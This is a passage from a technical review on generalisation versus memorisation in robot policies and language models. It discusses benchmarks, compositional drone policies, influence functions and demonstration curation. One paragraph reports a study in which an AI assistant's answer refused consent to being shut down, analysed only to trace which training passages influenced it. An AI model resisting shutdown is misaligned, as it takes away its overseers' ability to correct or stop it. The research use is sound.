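| Goal | 38% | 0% |

The contrast with π0.5's 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus is probably because new lighting, a new background or a new camera angle leaves the correct movement almost the same, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene and repeating a familiar action. If the target has moved or the task is different, the familiar action is wrong. Another model, *QuoVLA* (2026), succeeds in 99.6% of runs on ordinary LIBERO but scores as low as 10% on parts of LIBERO-PRO.

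The changed tasks are feasible. In *OpenRUA*, a general coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 controlled the robot and succeeded in 87.0% of runs on LIBERO-PRO, without any robot-policy training or earlier experience of the tasks. It had no stored demonstrations to repeat, which may have helped.

*StellaVLA* (2026) reports a more direct test of what a nearby example contributes, using a policy that receives a demonstration of the task as part of its input. The policy's success rate was 23.5 percentage points higher than a similar model's when the camera moved and 14.7 points higher when the arm started elsewhere. When the objects' layout changed, the difference was only 0.1 points, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene, so it could show the policy which steps to take but not where to reach.

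Other disturbances still cause large losses. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, including blurred images, noisy position readings and delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. GR00T interpolated between demonstrations in the comparison by He and colleagues, and a newer version of it fell from 95% to 57% in these tests. Covering part of the camera's view reduced success the most, but it also removes information that any policy would need, so it is weak evidence about whether policies copy their training examples.

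OpenVLA-OFT doesn't need the instruction in a familiar scene, but it doesn't ignore language entirely, since the wrong words can disrupt it. Fei and colleagues found that it did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. Chen and colleagues found that it coped moderately well with typing errors and rephrasing, but that distracting text in the instruction cut its success to 0.4% of the normal level.

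### New combinations of familiar factors

Sometimes every element of a situation is familiar to a policy but the combination is new, so no single training example shows everything the policy must do. The policies that Zhou and colleagues tested could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction included both tasks.

In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) had more success with simulated drone racing. Each task combined one of eight tracks with one of three gate sizes. The track mainly determines the path and the gate size mainly determines the speed, because the drone has to fly more slowly through a narrow gate. The researchers trained on 14 of the 20 feasible combinations and held out the other six. Every track and every gate size appeared in training.

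Their policy learns the effect of each factor separately and adds them up. At each denoising step, the combined direction is

s = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₀),

where s₀ is the direction with neither factor known, s₁ the direction with only the track known, and s₂ the direction with only the gate size known. To learn all three, the network has each factor hidden from it 10% of the time during training.

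Suppose speeds follow bell curves of equal width, with averages of 6 m/s overall, 5 m/s on a winding track and 4 m/s for narrow gates. The combined average for a winding track with narrow gates is then 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 m/s. This can be slower than any demonstration, so it need not be a copy or an average of stored speeds. The calculation is exact only if the two factors are independent given the action and the observation.

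The six held-out tasks had 30 gates in total.

| Policy | Gates passed |
|---|---|
| Without the track or gate size as input | 3 |
| Separate networks, combined with the formula | 3 |
| One network, combined with the formula | 26 |
| The same network, given both factors at once | 29 |
| One network that always saw both factors in training | 29 |
| One network also trained on the held-out tasks | 30 |

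The formula was therefore not the reason for the good results. A single network that received both factors did slightly better without it, and with 14 training tasks, hiding factors during training made no difference. Hiding them helped when the training data were sparser. With eight of the 20 combinations in training, networks trained with hidden factors passed 21 to 29 of the 58 held-out gates, and those trained without hidden factors passed 2 to 9. With expert speed as a third factor and eight of 60 combinations in training, the networks trained with hidden factors passed 66 to 85 of 266 gates, and the others passed 14 to 29.

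Mitra and colleagues also made the factors interact by changing the expert's speed so that narrow gates slowed the drone more on winding tracks. As they strengthened this effect, the number of held-out gates the drone passed with the formula fell from 26 to 11. The network that received both factors at once was unaffected.

These results suggest that the combined policy doesn't copy a whole demonstration chosen without regard to the task, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't copy one from the same track. A run slow and precise enough for narrow gates would probably also pass through wide ones, and three of the six held-out tasks had wide gates. The main comparison doesn't include a policy that copies a demonstration from the same track. On three held-out tasks, the combined policy stayed within about 0.1 m of the expert's path, which is better evidence against copying than the number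 of gates passed.

The held-out task with narrow gates is a harder test, because a demonstration from the same track with larger gates would be too fast or too imprecise. On this task, the combined policy passed one of three gates, while the network trained on the task passed all three. Narrow gates were also the rarest size in the training data, so the policy had the fewest examples to learn their effect from.

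## Tracing behaviour to individual training examples

Retraining a policy without each of its training examples in turn would show which ones an action depends on, but would take far too much computation. Influence functions use only the finished model to estimate how an output would change if a single example were missing from the training set. The similarity score of He and colleagues instead measures how closely an action resembles each demonstration, and the closest one need not be the one the action depends on.

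### The influence formula

Suppose a model has finished training on n examples, and f is an output of interest, such as the length of a reach. Removing example zᵢ and retraining changes f by approximately

Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ).

∇ℓ(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on the example. It points towards parameters that fit the example less well, which is the direction in which training on the other examples would move the model if this one were removed. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters, so multiplying by its inverse moves weakly constrained parameters further. ∇f converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the formula by slightly changing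 one example's weight in the loss and calculating how far the minimum moves.

Suppose the model f(x) = wx is trained on the three cup demonstrations, with reaches of 12, 22 and 35 cm for cups at 10, 20 and 30 cm. Training gives w = 1.15, so the model reaches 27.6 cm for a cup at 24 cm. With a loss of half the squared error, H is the average of the squared inputs, (100 + 400 + 900)/3 ≈ 467. For the cup at 20 cm, the model reaches 23 cm instead of the demonstrated 22 cm, so the error is 1 and the gradient of the loss is 1 × 20 = 20. The gradient of the output for the cup at 24 cm is 24, so removing the 20 cm demonstration should change that reach by about ⅓ × 24 × 20/467 ≈ 0.34 cm.

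| Demonstration removed | Estimated change | Actual change after refitting | Change for a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at 10 cm | −0.09 cm | −0.09 cm | 0 |
| Cup at 20 cm | +0.34 cm | +0.48 cm | +13 cm |
| Cup at 30 cm | −0.26 cm | −0.72 cm | 0 |

The formula gets every sign right but ranks the wrong demonstration first. It treats H as fixed, but removing the cup at 30 cm takes away 900 of the 1,400 in the sum of squares, so the remaining data constrain w much less. With thousands of examples, a single example rarely contributes such a large share.

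In a lookup table, by contrast, only the retrieved entry affects the reach. Removing that entry makes the reach jump from 22 to 35 cm, because the table then retrieves the next nearest entry.

### Influence and similarity

In the one-parameter model, a demonstration's distance from the cup's current position is a poor predictor of its influence. With the cup at 10 cm, removing the demonstration at 10 cm changes the reach by 0.04 cm, while removing the one at 30 cm changes it by 0.3 cm.

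Duplicates weaken the link further. If the dataset contains the demonstration at 30 cm twice, removing one copy changes the reach for a cup at 24 cm by only 0.16 cm, because the remaining copy has most of the same effect. Removing both changes it by 0.88 cm, nearly three times the sum of the two single removals. The path kernel attributed most of a prediction to the earlier training example at 3, but that example has no influence, because the trained model fits it exactly and its loss gradient is zero.

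Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, show how similarity enters the calculation for robot policies. They leave out H and compare the loss gradients of a demonstration of the target task and a candidate from another task. If the policy's last layer is linear, the dot product of these gradients for that layer is

(φ · φ′) × cos(e, e′) × ‖e‖ ‖e′‖,

where φ and φ′ are the embeddings of the two observations, and e and e′ are the policy's errors on them. The first factor is the similarity that a nearest-neighbour policy might use. The cosine is positive if the two errors point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. A candidate from an almost identical scene therefore does harm if it pulls the action the wrong way.

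They tested this by taking one training step on a moment from each of four candidates and measuring the loss on other demonstrations of the target task.

| Candidate | Similarity | Agreement of errors | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 0.54 | 0.64 | −17.6% |
| First pair, B | 0.72 | −0.32 | +12.1% |
| Second pair, A | 0.70 | 0.48 | −6.6% |
| Second pair, B | 0.76 | −0.23 | +4.4% |

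In both pairs, the more similar candidate made the policy worse at the target task. These are hand-picked cases, but the same thing happened when the researchers selected whole demonstrations for placing a book in the back compartment of a caddy. A method based on visual similarity chose 23 demonstrations from the same scene, but these put the book in the front compartment. The researchers' method chose four of those and 22 from a different scene, where the book went in the back.

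### Scoring demonstrations by task success

Because a low loss on demonstrations doesn't guarantee success, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate each demonstration's effect on success itself. They run the trained policy many times and give each run a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in a run, the influence formula estimates how much the demonstration raised the probability of that action. The demonstration's score is the average over runs of

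(R/T) Σ (influence of the demonstration on each action),

where T is the number of steps. Suppose a demonstration's influence averages 0.2 per action in a successful run and 0.5 in a failed one. Its score is (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15, so the policy should do better without it.

In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and one third showed it being picked up first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After retraining on demonstrations selected by score, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Comparing images with the training data couldn't have identified the problem, because shifting the weight didn't change how the bin looked.

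Another task was to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if a second book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. In the training examples, each motion appeared more often with one background colour, and the policy often chose the motion based on the colour. Horizontal pulls in front of a white background were harmful according to the scores. Removing many of them raised success from 44% to 84%, even though their background matched the test scene's.

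The importance of each demonstration to a policy depends on the task. In simulation, about 15% of the dataset was enough for the best performance at lifting an object, but removing almost any demonstration reduced performance on Square, the ring-and-peg task.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses ten successful demonstrations as the target, so it needs no test runs. It scores each recorded action by its best gradient match among the target actions and averages the scores over each demonstration. From a set of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at placing a can, the method picked out the successful ones almost perfectly. A policy retrained on its selection succeeded in 99.2% of runs, compared with 76.0% for the best similarity method. For a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. These datasets were especially hard for similarity methods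 because they contained many outright failures, which often look much like successes.

In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) fit a datamodel, which predicts a policy's performance from the list of examples in its training set. In the simplest version, they train policies on many random subsets and use linear regression to estimate how much each example adds to performance. A faster version estimates this by differentiating through the training process. Both versions can measure performance by loss on held-out demonstrations instead of robot trials, which lowered success only slightly in the task where they compared the two measures. On 50 simulated tasks, choosing training data with a datamodel beat the best earlier methods by 10%.

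Higher success after selection is weak evidence that the influence estimates are accurate, because selecting demonstrations without them can also raise success. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports higher success after retraining on demonstrations selected only by how smooth their movements were.

Agia and colleagues found that data selected for a small diffusion policy also improved π0, so some of their scores probably reflect faults in the demonstrations that would hurt any policy.

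The gains also shrink in less favourable comparisons. Jeong and colleagues used each method to choose 450 of 4,500 demonstrations of other tasks to help a policy learn ten new tasks. The success rate was 30.9% with random selection, 29.8% with Lee and colleagues' method, 30.8% with Dass and colleagues' method and 35.3% with Jeong and colleagues' own method. When they replaced their approximation with the exact gradient product, the success rate fell to 32.0%.

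### Wording and ideas in language models

For a language model, f is usually the log-probability of an answer, and the training examples are passages of text. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects, including the history of the Anglican church. For the largest model, the most influential passages shared few words with the answer but had a related theme. One was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

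The influence was spread over many passages. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 (an increase of about 11%) were rare, and none reached 1 in the eight cases the researchers plotted. They concluded that typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of passages. Surprisingly, a passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question.

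In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics questions. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents.

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
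|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, influential documents more often showed a method. For questions about finding the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. If a model were looking up answers, it would depend on different documents for each question.

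The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Some documents in the sample contained answers to intermediate steps and still didn't rank highly.

### Retraining without the influential texts

Two studies from late 2026 check influence scores against retraining. They use much smaller models, because each check means training a model from scratch.

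In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 points of English grammar in five models with about 67 million parameters. One was the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in a sentence such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it and ranked the rest by influence. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the training set, and retrained.

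For every point of grammar and every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary reduced accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 direct examples. The researchers could test direct examples for five of the points, although in some cases many others remained in the training data. The loss was mostly confined to the grammar in question, with a median of 11.4 points there and 0.3 points on the rest.

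The influential sentences often shared part of the relevant grammatical structure. They met at least some of the conditions for a direct example at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. This is good evidence that examples can be influential because of their structure even when they share few words with the test.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all the training sentences they could find that supported a fact or a point of grammar, retrained the model, and kept the cases where it no longer gave the right answer. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, would find the removed sentences. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the relevant property, but for facts the share was at most 35%.

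With facts from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named just one. Many of these sentences may still have helped, since a model can learn from them which answers are common. By the reported figures, the model had learned about 660 of the facts tested and lost 261 of them, fewer than half, when it was retrained without the direct evidence. It may have kept the rest through indirect evidence or through sentences that the search missed.

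### Where the estimates fail

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large networks have many equally good sets, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues explain that the scores then describe how the existing model would change if an example were given slightly more or less weight and the model stayed close to its current parameters and outputs. Retraining from scratch could produce a quite different network. Sindlinger and colleagues note that even the true effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to the randomness of training, which makes it hard to measure.

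Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the data. Lee and colleagues got worse selections when they averaged over the target actions instead of taking the best match. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations of H and found that one was best for grammar and another for facts. Scaling all gradients to the same length, a common adjustment, seems to have moved fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." up their rankings. When Jeong and colleagues used a new random seed to rerun the robot methods that train on the candidates, the two selections overlapped by only 40% to 55%. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

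Adding up individual scores also misses effects that examples have as a group, as with the duplicated cup demonstration. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores interactions between demonstrations. Dass and colleagues score clusters of neighbouring steps because the effect of a single example is too small to measure reliably. *TiKMiX* (2025) extends the formula to whole domains of a language model's training data. Scoring a group as a unit reduces the noise but no longer identifies individual examples.

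These problems matter least where researchers removed the selected examples and retrained. Whatever the scores measure, the sentences that Dai and colleagues removed were more important than those with similar vocabulary, and the book-pulling robot did better without many demonstrations that matched its background. The shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models has weaker support, because no one retrained the 52-billion-parameter model to check it. Support for the finding about mathematical methods falls between these, because Ruis and colleagues confirmed by retraining that their scores identify important documents, but only for the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Claims that a single example caused a specific output are the least secure.

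These methods could help test the lookup account in robots. If a policy copies the demonstration nearest to the cup, removing that demonstration and retraining should make the reach jump to match the next nearest one, while removing any other demonstration should change almost nothing. The robot experiments described here removed many demonstrations at once and counted successes, so they don't show whether this happens.
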